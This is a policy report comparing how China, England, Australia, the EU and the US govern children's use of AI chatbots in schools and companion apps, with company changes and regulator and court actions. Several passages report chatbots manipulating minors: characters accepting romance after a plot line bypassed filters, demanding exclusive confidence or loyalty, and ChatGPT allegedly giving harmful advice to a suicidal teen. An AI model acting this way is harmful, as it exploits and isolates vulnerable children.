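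A week later the education minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools at all (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). He was answering a Conservative question about a "Wild West" of chatbots and may have meant consumer products. Taken literally, his answer contradicts both the department's standards, which list tutoring chatbots as an acceptable use, and the government's plan to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils. Human tutors object to that plan because the tools may lack human oversight (Kenney, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, 2026).

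### Australia's states build their own tools

Australia's education ministers adopted an advisory national framework for generative AI in schools in 2023. One of its broad principles is that teachers should make clear, for each piece of work, how pupils may or may not use AI.

Australia's states run its public schools, and most of them blocked ChatGPT in early 2023. New South Wales then built its own chatbot, NSWEduChat, and in October 2025 opened it to all public school pupils from Year 5 (about age 10). It answers only school-related questions. If a pupil asks for an essay, it responds with guiding questions. South Australia worked with Microsoft on a similar tool, EdChat.

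A state that owns its chatbot can change the chatbot's behaviour in every public school at once, whereas England has to persuade suppliers to follow its advice. But the state also has to keep the chatbot good enough that pupils don't prefer the assistant on their phones.

### EU law covers marking and emotion recognition

Member states decide what their schools teach, so no EU law governs whether a pupil may use a chatbot for an essay. But the AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is used to decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assign pupils to a level of education or monitor them for cheating in exams. From December 2027, providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The high-risk category probably covers a chatbot that grades an essay but not one that only suggests a better opening sentence.

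Since 2 February 2025, schools in the EU have been banned from using AI to infer pupils' emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers a camera that rates how bored a class looks, but not the software that the English standards recommend for detecting distress in typed messages.

The ban does not apply at home, where a companion app may still analyse a 15-year-old's voice to infer her emotions, subject to the Act's other rules, even though the app's maker has more to gain from this information than the makers of school software. China has no comparable ban for schools. Its 2025 guide suggests analysing pupils' behaviour and learning data to warn of a psychological crisis, and cautions only against biased algorithms.

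### American districts write their own policies

The United States has no national rule on pupils' use of AI. Local school districts make most of the decisions, and their policies can change quickly. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and dropped the ban four months later.

More than half of US states have published guidance on AI in schools, which is usually advisory. Since 2024, Tennessee has required school boards to adopt an AI policy, and Ohio gave its districts until July 2026 to do the same. Both laws leave most of the policy's content to the district, so one district may forbid uses of AI that another teaches.

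### One essay under five systems

Suppose that the 12-year-old has to write an essay about a family memory and wants a chatbot's help with the first draft.

| Place | What governs the school | Binding? | What the 12-year-old may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2025 guide | Advisory, without penalties | In grade 6, use AI only when a teacher leads; in grade 7, analyse AI text but not copy it |
| England | The school's policy; national product standards | Standards advisory; certification proposed | If the school agrees, get hints first and more help after trying |
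| New South Wales | National framework; state chatbot | Framework advisory; the state controls its tool | Answer NSWEduChat's questions and write the essay herself |
| EU | School and national rules; AI Act | AI Act binding; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Depends on the school; the Act does not limit drafting |
| United States | District policy, often the teacher | Depends on the district | Anything from no use to full use with disclosure |

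The Chinese limit is the clearest, but it is awkward for a child this age. Many Chinese pupils turn 12 in grade 6 and start middle school the following autumn, so the rule that applies to them can change over one summer. The guide also discourages heavy use of AI for personal expression at any age, so using it to summarise a science article would raise fewer objections than using it to write about a family memory.

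A lesson under the English standards would be similar to one using the Australian tool, with the chatbot asking what the child remembers before it helps with the wording. However, the English standards would not stop a school from buying a product that writes the essay for the child.

### What happens in schools

Pupils' use of AI has grown faster than the rules on it. In *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》*, 唐 and 刘 (2026) report that over 60% of the more than 8,500 pupils surveyed in seven Chinese provinces in 2025 had used AI. They also write that many pupils who hand in well-structured, elegant holiday essays struggle to write in closed-book exams, a pattern familiar to teachers elsewhere.

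Chinese schools do not seem to treat the limit for primary pupils as a strict ban. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote approvingly about a sixth-grader in Shenyang who uses Doubao to check her answers to difficult maths questions. Her school encourages pupils to use AI as a learning assistant. *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* (Zou, 2025), a report on the guide, carried a photograph of primary pupils in Jiangsu province revising their essays with AI. The guide permits this if a teacher was leading.

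The best figures on school policies come from the US. In surveys published in September 2025 by RAND, a research organisation, 45% of school principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI, and only 34% of teachers reported one on AI and academic honesty. While 35% of district leaders said they trained pupils to use AI, more than 80% of pupils said that no teacher had explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork. This suggests that much of the training never reached the classroom. Ohio's deadline for districts to adopt an AI policy came after the surveys, so more districts probably have one now.

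Training for teachers is also patchy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed about 800 teachers in the summer of 2025 and found that just under half had received any AI training from their school or district. Teachers' own use of AI varies widely between countries. In the OECD's 2024 survey of about 280,000 teachers and school leaders in 55 education systems, 36% of lower secondary teachers on average had used AI in their work, compared with 66% in Australia and under 20% in France.

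The evidence for England is thinner and is mostly testimony. Witnesses told the House of Commons Education Committee in September 2026 that school leaders were struggling to keep up, according to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026). The Department for Education (2025) offers training on the safe use of AI, which it recommends to all staff but does not require. In August 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT reached pupils, the department hired a consultancy to write national standards for how teachers use AI, according to Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026).

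It is hard to say how often pupils break the rules. Pew's figure on cheating reflects American teenagers' impressions of how common it is at their schools, not their own behaviour. Where a school has no policy, it is also unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a pupil may see asking AI for an outline as research, while her teacher sees the outline as someone else's work.

### Should schools restrict AI or teach with it?

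The case for restriction is that pupils learn to organise an argument by writing essays, so a chatbot that writes the essay for them removes that practice. Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026) reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, head of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, has called "outsourcing" pupils' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential. He compared it with the harm done by giving young people unlimited access to smartphones. Schools Week's opinion article *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026) warns that pupils may get a better grade now but have a gap in their knowledge later.

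The opposing argument is that pupils will use AI anyway, so they should learn to use it well. Cai Ke, a professor at Minzu University of China, told 唐 and 刘 that a blanket ban could make pupils' AI use even harder to see. He thinks schools should ask how far a pupil may use AI, who judges that and what record of the work remains. Fewer than one in ten young people think that education is preparing them for a world with AI, according to a report covered in Tes' *AI-savvy students may not see school as ‘legitimate use’ of time* (2026).

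One experiment helps explain why both sides can be right. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey as they practised maths. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints written by teachers, and a third group had only their books and notes. Both chatbots greatly improved pupils' scores during practice. In a later exam without chatbots, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the group without AI.

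That supports the English and Australian approach of controlling how the chatbot answers. It supports spending money on AI tutors less strongly, since even the better version did not raise exam results. The experiment was short and involved older pupils doing maths, so it can't show how a 12-year-old's writing would develop over several years. China's limit on primary pupils is a reasonable precaution while the long-term effects are unknown, especially as teachers can still show a class what the technology gets wrong. An English teacher in the Xinhua report did this when an image generator drew a character called Kitty as a cat.

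Every approach is weakest on homework. If the school's chatbot won't write a pupil's essay, she can use a consumer assistant at home, and software meant to detect AI writing makes enough mistakes that the Chinese guide warns teachers not to rely on it too heavily. Having pupils write the first draft in class, by hand or on a locked-down computer, would avoid the problem without age checks or detectors, though it takes up lesson time.

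## What did AI companies change when the rules arrived?

Outside school, the chatbots that children use changed considerably between August 2025 and August 2026. American companies mostly acted after lawsuits and bad publicity. In Australia and China, the changes cluster around the dates when new rules took effect, 9 March and 15 July 2026 respectively. No company has to comply yet with the EU's KIDS Act, the planned British rules or the 2027 laws in California and New York, so it is too early to look for their effects.

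### American companies acted after lawsuits and bad press

Meta began changing its chatbots after Reuters revealed in August 2025 that the company's internal guidelines had allowed them to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta said it would train the chatbots to avoid romance, self-harm and eating disorders in conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause also covered users who said they were adults but whom Meta's age-inference system classified as teenagers. Both groups could still use the general assistant.

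Character.AI gave up more when it announced in October 2025, a year after Sewell Setzer's mother sued it, that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, but no law required the change. California's SB 243, signed two weeks earlier, lets minors keep chatting with characters. In *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, Sofi (2026) calls the change a complete ban on minors, though minors could still use other features, such as interactive stories. Sofi criticises it as "liability management" because the company removed the users most likely to come to harm but kept the design that creates attachment for adults.

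OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert when the system detects acute distress. OpenAI began inferring users' ages in January 2026. *ChatGPT now reminds teenage users to take a break* (Claire, 2026) reports that the company added break reminders for teenagers and another parental control in July. California already required companion chatbots to provide such reminders, so the law may have been part of the reason.

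In August OpenAI combined these measures in a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Just Security reports that the safeguards for teenagers reduce sexual and romantic role play, graphic content and depictions of self-harm. The limit on romantic role play goes further than the California and New York laws now in force require.

In 2025 Google opened Gemini to under-13s whose parents manage their accounts through its Family Link service, and it lets those parents switch the chatbot off. Common Sense Media rated both the under-13 and the teenage versions "high risk" that September, saying they looked like the adult product with some safety features added.

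Tests of ChatGPT's settings also found that a child can easily end up without them. In 2025, a Washington Post columnist got round the parental controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute found much the same problem when its test accounts never switched to the teenage version.

Most of these changes by American companies apply worldwide. Meta and Character.AI announced theirs for all young users, and OpenAI places people in the teenage version based on age, whatever their country. However, OpenAI launched age inference later in the EU because of regional requirements.

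### Four companion services answer an Australian regulator

The clearest before-and-after record comes from Australia. In October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to four companion services asking how they had protected children between July and September. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, sets out their answers and what they did next. eSafety did not test the services, so the table shows only what the companies admitted, and their protections may have been weaker than they reported.

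| Service | Australians aged 10–17 who had used it | Gaps in July–September 2025, besides weak age checks | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | No action against accounts whose prompts sought new child abuse material | Introduced age assurance and removed chat for under-18s in early 2026 |
| Chai | 1% | No crisis referral; no action against users found to be under age | Ended free access by 8 March 2026 |
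| Chub AI | 0.4% | No crisis referral or safety staff; no checks on what its models produced | Blocked Australian users from 1 October 2025 |
| Nomi | 0.3% | No crisis referral or dedicated safety staff; no checks for self-harm or pornography in prompts to half its models | Promised further age assurance |

All four had relied on self-declared ages, app store ratings or both. They differed much more in size. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5, while Nomi had none among its seven employees. A law that requires every service to test its models and review reports will be hardest for companies like Nomi to follow, but the children who use their services need protection just as much.

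Character.AI's response matters most because it had by far the most young users. The company went further than the Age-Restricted Material Codes required, since they would have let it keep teenagers if it blocked the restricted material. But it announced the removal of chat before the codes applied, so Australian law affected the timing at most.

Chai's response is easier to connect with the codes. The company said Australians had no free access by 8 March, the day before the chatbot rules took effect. The paywall doesn't check age, so although it probably keeps out most 12-year-olds, who would need someone to pay, a 15-year-old with a bank card could still subscribe. eSafety notes that Australians can still download the app.

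Chub AI blocked access from Australia two weeks before eSafety sent its notice. eSafety links the decision to its wider contact with the company over protecting children. Chub had already hidden explicit characters from Australians. Anyone who searched for some of them saw a message saying that the law restricted the content and advising them to use a VPN. A VPN would also get around the block on the whole service, because it works by location.

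Nomi did the least. It made a promise about age checks and gave its characters a hidden instruction to refuse child abuse material and not to encourage self-harm.

Apple's change may reach further than any of these because it also covers adult-rated apps whose makers don't answer letters from eSafety. In February 2026, Apple announced tighter age checks in Australia for downloading apps rated R18+. Until then, its checks had applied only if a parent had turned on parental controls.

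### China's largest assistants drop their characters

Some Chinese companies had already changed their products under pressure from the press and local officials. Sixth Tone reports that MiniMax, a leading AI developer, removed its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content. In spring 2026 the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily tested three companion apps and found sexualised characters and teenage modes that a user could skip with one tap. One character told the tester that it was never too early to fall in love, even in middle school.

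Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) reports what happened next. Internet officials in Hangzhou made EchoMe, one of the three, withdraw from app stores, and it had not returned by 21 July. Zhumengdao, another of the three, began requiring identity checks for users who said they were adults. MoMood, a similar app, suspended its whole service on 21 May to bring it into line with the rules. Officials had published the Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services in April, so these companies were responding to the coming law as well as to the coverage.

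The biggest withdrawals came just before the Measures took effect. Tencent removed the characters from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. In the first days of July, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao announced that they would do the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Qwen switched off humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and the rest by 15 July, the day Doubao removed its characters. Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason and did not mention the law.

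All three companies removed far more than the law prohibits. The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, but adults lost their characters too. People who had built a tutor or a named work assistant lost them as well, although the Measures exclude tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the companies did not sort the permitted characters from the forbidden ones because a character built for work can turn into a confidant over many conversations, and a company with so many user-made characters can't check each one. The technology analyst Tian Feng added that large assistants easily exceed the user thresholds for a safety assessment and would be responsible for everything their users had created. Closing the feature was the cheapest way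 to comply.

ByteDance, however, stayed in the market. It gave Doubao users three months, until 15 October, to move their data to Maoxiang, its own companion app. This shifted the legal risk from its main assistant to a smaller product.

### The companion apps on the first day

Apps that offer only companionship would have had to close if they removed their characters. Beijing Daily's *"AI陪伴"新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) describes what reporters found when they tried five such apps as the Measures took effect.

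| App | What a new user had to do | What minors could use |
|---|---|---|
| EVE | Verify a real name at login | Nothing, because the service is for adults only |
| MoMood | State an age; adults also gave a name, identity number and emergency contact | A restricted version |
| Zhumengdao | Start without a real-name check | 40 minutes a day, with a reminder to rest every 15 minutes and limits on spending |
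| Xingye | Start without a real-name check | A few characters, after giving a guardian's details; no access from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Maoxiang | Start without a real-name check | A page of study characters, but no chat |

Zhumengdao's minor mode was the most detailed. It divided minors into three age groups and capped spending at RMB 50 (about US$7) per payment and RMB 200 a month. Users aged 9 to 15 could open only a few characters, including a farming simulator and one that gives compliments. Its daily limit of 40 minutes was the same as the one the CAC had proposed in 2023 for children under eight.

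These limits apply only to users whom the company has identified as minors, and three of the five apps did little to identify them. Some teenagers wrote on social media that nothing had changed on 15 July, while others had to verify their identity after an update. Maoxiang did look for clues in conversation, and it showed a warning about underage use when a reporter claimed to be 13, but the reporter could close the warning and continue. This seems inconsistent with the provider's duty to act once it has identified a minor.

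Teenagers also have a strong reason not to admit their age. One told Beijing Daily that a user who chose "under 18" could not change it back and lost the characters they had talked to for months. The reporters saw this as a sign that the barrier works, at least for users identified as under 18.

### What minor mode let through

Press accounts disagree about Maoxiang's minor mode. Beijing Daily found that the mode's study characters appeared on screen but could not be used. Just Security, citing the same investigation, says that four characters remained: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor.

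A third account, Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026), is less reassuring. The newspaper tested ten apps and published the results on 14 July, the day before the Measures took effect. In Maoxiang's minor mode, a character agreed to be the user's father and told the user to confide only in him from then on. ByteDance may have changed the app between the two tests, which would explain most of the difference.

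All ten apps had a minor mode, but none fully blocked intimate relationships in it, and only two, Zhumengdao and talkmaker, had any way to check identity. Some characters at first refused to become a boyfriend. When the reporters typed a line of plot saying that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other, several characters treated the romance as established. The filters checked single requests but did not track how the relationship developed, which is what the Measures regulate.

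Crisis support was also weak. Only Zhumengdao displayed a helpline when the reporters expressed extreme distress. But in its minor mode, the compliment character agreed to be the user's partner and demanded that the user promise never to like anyone else. Two days later, Beijing Daily listed a character of the same name among the few available to children aged 9 to 15.

None of this broke the Measures on 14 July, so a test from the following month is more informative. The Beijing News reported it in *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), and 羊城派 covered it at greater length in *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026). Of the eight companion apps tested, two required real names, but neither compared the user's face with the identity document. The other six showed a prompt to turn on minor mode, which anyone could dismiss. On some apps the lowest age a user could enter was 18, so the company's records would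 list no minors.

One of the two apps with real-name checks offered minors the same four study characters that Just Security lists for Maoxiang. The article doesn't name the app, but if it was Maoxiang, ByteDance had tightened its checks within a month. Another app, rated 18+, locked minors out overnight and limited them to two hours a day. But when a reporter flirted with a "genius inventor" character in its minor mode, the character played along and called him "husband". The same conversation included three offers of paid extras in 11 exchanges.

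A pupil in her last year of middle school, whom the article calls Zhou Qi, got around the checks. She kept four accounts on one app, three of them registered as an adult. When the app began to require real names, she entered the identity numbers of her father, mother and sister. She talked to her characters for two or three hours a day in term time and at least five in the holidays, without her parents' knowledge.

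AI characters in video games did better in an earlier test. 21st Century Business Herald's *手游未保测评* (2026) reported in June that the built-in AI of two popular mobile games responded reasonably to requests for romance and to expressions of despair. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because the games' makers have worked under strict rules on minors since 2021 and lose little when a character declines a romance.

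### Where the users went

When the large assistants withdrew, users moved to the companion apps. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) found people discussing how to carry a character's personality over to Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao or Yuni Neko, and how to get round those apps' restrictions. Rival companies bought advertisements to attract these users. Several apps reported an influx of users and began to check identities, according to Sixth Tone.

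Nobody has published figures on how many of these users were minors. But for a 15-year-old who had built a friendly character in Doubao, the move could easily be a step towards riskier products. Doubao is a general assistant with a character feature, while the companion apps open on a page of romantic plots and charge for more intimacy. After a reporter exchanged about ten messages with a new character on Xingye, the app sent a notice of new "secrets" that cost about RMB 4 to unlock.

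Money also helps explain why the two kinds of company reacted differently. Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, brought in US$18.75 million in the first three quarters of 2025, about 35% of the revenue of their owner, MiniMax. A company that earns this much of its revenue from an app will look for the smallest change that keeps it in the stores. Adult users complained that characters had become duller and that good conversation cost more. Industry commentators blamed both the new compliance work and a business model that had never covered the cost of free chat. Zhou Qi had noticed the decline in the second half of 2025, long before the Measures, so the rules cannot be the only cause.

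Some apps added identity checks and changed little else. After 15 July, Southern Metropolis Daily still found many sexualised characters in the public library of 喵呜小手机, one of the apps it had exposed in the spring. Xingye published a phone number for reporting harmful content, but when Beijing Daily rang it, a recording said the line was out of service.

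## What have regulators and courts done about breaches?

The only known fines over minors' access to AI services in the five jurisdictions are three from Italy and one from the UK. A Rome court has annulled the largest. Character.AI and Google have settled with several American families on secret terms. No court is known to have decided, after a full trial, whether a chatbot company was liable for harm to a child.

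### Italy's three fines

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted most often. It enforces the GDPR, so it looks at how companies handle personal data and check ages, not at whether an AI character is good for teenagers.

The Garante's first case concerned Replika, a companion app made by the American company Luka. The regulator stopped Luka from using Italians' data in February 2023 and fined it €5 million on 10 April 2025 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, 2025). Luka had no adequate legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Penalizes Character.AI Owner Over Child Safety and Privacy Controls* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Garante also ordered Luka to bring its data processing into line with the GDPR. When it announced the fine, it said it had started a second inquiry, into how Luka developed and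 trained the model (Garante Privacy, 2025). Luka challenged the fine in court, and no ruling has come to light.

The case against OpenAI was bigger. On 30 March 2023 the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, ten days after a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. It was also concerned about the lack of age checks. On 2 November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches, including the lack of age checks, and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

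The court decided only which authority had the right to judge OpenAI and did not rule on age checks, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine*. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it is based. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base. The judge held that a case without a final decision must then move to the new lead authority. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were over before the Dublin office existed. The judge disagreed, because a court would then have to examine the breach before knowing who could investigate it.

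The Irish authority now handles the complaint about ChatGPT's early age checks and is not known to have decided it. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026 either. The same article credits the Garante's temporary ban with getting OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. The fine came 19 months after the ban and produced only a bank guarantee, which the court later declared void.

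The third case is the smallest and the closest to companion chatbots for children. On 3 July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI's owner €158,000 and ordered it to correct its practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026). The Italian news agency Radiocor lists the failings as poor privacy information, a late assessment of the risks to users' data, a late appointment of an EU representative, and weaknesses in age checks and safeguards for minors. Mancino (2026) concludes in *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele* that asking users their age is not enough. The fine came more than seven months after the date by which Character.AI had promised to end open-ended chat for under-18s.

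No penalty has come to light under the EU's AI Act or Digital Services Act over a chatbot's treatment of minors.

### Britain has fined an undressing site, not a companion

Ofcom's only known fine on an AI service over age checks was against Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site, where software turns photos of people into fake nudes. On 20 November 2025, Ofcom (2025) fined the company £50,000 for not having highly effective age checks and £5,000 for not complying with a request for information. In setting the larger fine, Ofcom took into account that Itai Tech had blocked British users soon after the investigation opened.

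On 15 January 2026, Ofcom opened its first case against a companion chatbot. It is investigating Novi, whose companion site Joi had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK, according to Ofcom (2026). Ofcom suspects that Novi let children reach pornography without an effective age check. It also suspects that the company never properly assessed whether children could use the site, according to its *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026). The case was still open in June, and no decision is known.

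Ofcom had opened its investigation into X three days earlier, after reports that people were using Grok on X to make sexualised images. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it then found a separate fault that, in certain conditions, let accounts that had not been age-checked see pornography X had put behind an age check. X fixed the fault at once. On 14 October Ofcom set the child-protection part of the case aside, without deciding whether X had broken the law, and concentrated on illegal content.

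That was a reasonable use of limited staff, and children got the fix sooner than they would have through a fine. But the outcome leaves other companies with no ruling on what counts as a breach, and a company that expects the same treatment can wait to fix a fault until Ofcom finds it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction*, Ofcom could not investigate illegal images made by Grok's standalone version, but it was still considering a separate case about that version's age checks.

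In October 2023, the UK Information Commissioner issued a preliminary notice to Snap, which it suspected of not properly assessing the risks that My AI, the general chatbot inside Snapchat, posed to teenagers. Snap redid its risk assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

### China summons and removes

Chinese officials mostly use measures that are faster than fines and leave less of a public record. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet office summoned the company behind the companion app Zhumengdao over content harmful to minors and ordered it to correct the problem immediately. The order apparently did not fix the problem, because Southern Metropolis Daily exposed Zhumengdao, among other apps, the following spring. Hangzhou officials went further and forced EchoMe out of the app stores.

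The CAC also runs national campaigns. In June 2025 it said the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. It did not say how many were companions or how many had young users, so the figure is hard to use here.

The harshest known outcome for a companion app came in September 2025, when a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for producing obscene material for profit. They appealed. The charge did not depend on the users' ages, but the prison sentences are a much stronger warning to a start-up than the fines in the 2026 Measures.

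Under those Measures, officials can also summon a company's legal representative after a serious safety incident, according to Just Security. No fine has become public since the rules took effect, although the newspaper tests in August found many problems that officials could have pursued.

### Australia is still asking questions

eSafety has not announced a penalty against a chatbot company under the codes that took effect on 9 March 2026. It has been requiring AI companies to show how they comply, according to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*, and a company that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to A$54.6 million, a limit that has risen from A$49.5 million. The notices it sent to four companion services in October 2025 were demands for information, not findings of a breach.

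Even so, most of those services had introduced restrictions by March, a more visible change than Ofcom's case against Novi had produced by June.

### The Setzer and Raine cases

In the United States, bereaved parents brought the most important cases. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, became deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had licensed Character's technology. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn families.

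In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including the argument that a chatbot app can be a product whose maker is liable for its design. The ruling did not decide whether Character.AI had caused the death. In January 2026, before a jury could consider that question, Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and several other families. Sofi notes that the terms are undisclosed. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it set no precedent for other parents and gave regulators no findings about how the product worked.

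Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, first used ChatGPT, a general assistant, for schoolwork. He later told it about his plans for suicide, and he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, a defective product and negligence. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him harmful advice and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one stepped in. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

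If both accounts of the messages are right, the case will depend on what a company must do once its software has detected that a child is in danger. Referring the child to a helpline would satisfy most American statutes now in force, but a jury could still decide that a careful company would have ended the conversation or called someone. No judgment in the case is known.

### States sue and the federal regulator studies

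State attorneys general have investigated and sued companies that offer AI chatbots. Texas began examining Character.AI and other services under its children's privacy laws in December 2024. PPC Land's *Texas launches investigations into Character.AI and Meta for children's privacy* reports that the state opened a second inquiry on 18 August 2025, into whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had misled users. No penalty from either inquiry is known. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026.

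OpenAI now faces the largest group of state cases. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight say OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for each age group. Under consumer protection law, the states need only show that the company's promises of safety were misleading, which is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. These cases are too new to have produced judgments.

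In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion features, limited harm to children and informed parents. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of a breach. Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, and none is known since.

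### Speed and size

The table separates penalties from steps that may lead to one.

| Case | Legal basis | Step and date | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | GDPR | Temporary block, February 2023; fine, April 2025 | €5 million | Court challenge; no ruling known |
| OpenAI, Italy | GDPR | Temporary ban, March 2023; fine, November 2024 | €15 million | Annulled, March 2026 |
| Character.AI, Italy | GDPR | Investigation, November 2024; fine, July 2026 | €158,000 | Fine and corrective orders |
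| Itai Tech, UK | Online Safety Act | Fine, November 2025 | £55,000 | Site blocked UK users |
| Novi, UK | Online Safety Act | Investigation, January 2026 | None | No decision known |
| X, UK | Online Safety Act | Investigation, January 2026 | None | Child-protection part set aside; rest open |
| EchoMe, China | Not published | Removal from app stores, by July 2026 | None | Still absent on 21 July |
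| AI chatbots, Australia | Industry codes | Compliance checks since March 2026 | None | No penalty announced |
| Seven companies, US | Federal Trade Commission Act | Information orders, September 2025 | None | No action known |
| Garcia and other families, US | Product liability, negligence | Garcia's suit, October 2024; settlements, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Settled |
| Raine, US | Product liability, negligence | Suit, August 2025 | None yet | No judgment known |
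| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | State law, including consumer protection | Suits, June and October 2026 | None yet | Pending |

Italy took about 26 months from its first order against Replika to issue a fine, and nearly 20 months to fine Character.AI. The Garcia case took 15 months to settle. Part of the delay comes from steps that protect the accused company. In the UK, for example, Ofcom has to collect evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply before it can make a final decision. Italy's emergency orders and China's removals are faster largely because they skip most of those steps. The Italian orders are public and can be challenged in court, whereas little is known about why EchoMe was removed or for how long.

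The fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. In mid-2025, Character.AI's chief executive said its revenue was running at more than $30 million a year, so the Italian fine of about $180,500 equaled roughly two days' revenue. OpenAI's €15 million fine was less than two days of its reported 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion. But OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the period in question, and the Cross-Border Data Forum article questioned whether it was proportionate. National regulators will always face this objection when they punish worldwide conduct, but fines based only on local sales will rarely be large enough for a big company to notice.

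Fines can also go uncollected. PPC Land reports a claim by the campaign group noyb that Ireland's authority, which is now responsible for OpenAI, had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large technology companies. Most of the rest were under appeal.

### Who finds the breach?

In the American cases, families had to find out for themselves what had gone wrong. The Raines learned what their son had told ChatGPT by reading the conversations on his phone after his death. Parents whose child is still alive may never see such conversations, and they would struggle to sue over a dependence that had not yet led to a crisis. In China, newspaper reporters did much of this work by posing as minors and publishing the chatbot characters' replies.

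Regulators elsewhere carried more of the burden. The Garante opened the Character.AI case on its own initiative. eSafety's notices shift some of the burden to companies, which must answer or risk a daily fine. But information requests work badly when the penalty for ignoring them is small. Itai Tech's £5,000 penalty for failing to comply with one was a tenth of its fine for missing age checks, so a company with something worse to hide might prefer not to answer.

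### Small providers abroad

Some companies do not reply to regulators. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of fapello.com's compliance*, Ofcom sent an adult site a formal request for information on 12 December 2025 and had received nothing by 12 May 2026, when it issued a provisional decision. The site's operator then had another 20 working days to respond. *Ofcom fines AVS Group GBP 1 million over children's access to pornography* (Antoniou, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Ofcom fined the operator of several adult sites £1 million, plus £50,000 for ignoring a request, with daily penalties if it still did not reply. Neither company runs a chatbot, but a small companion service could also ignore a regulator's requests.

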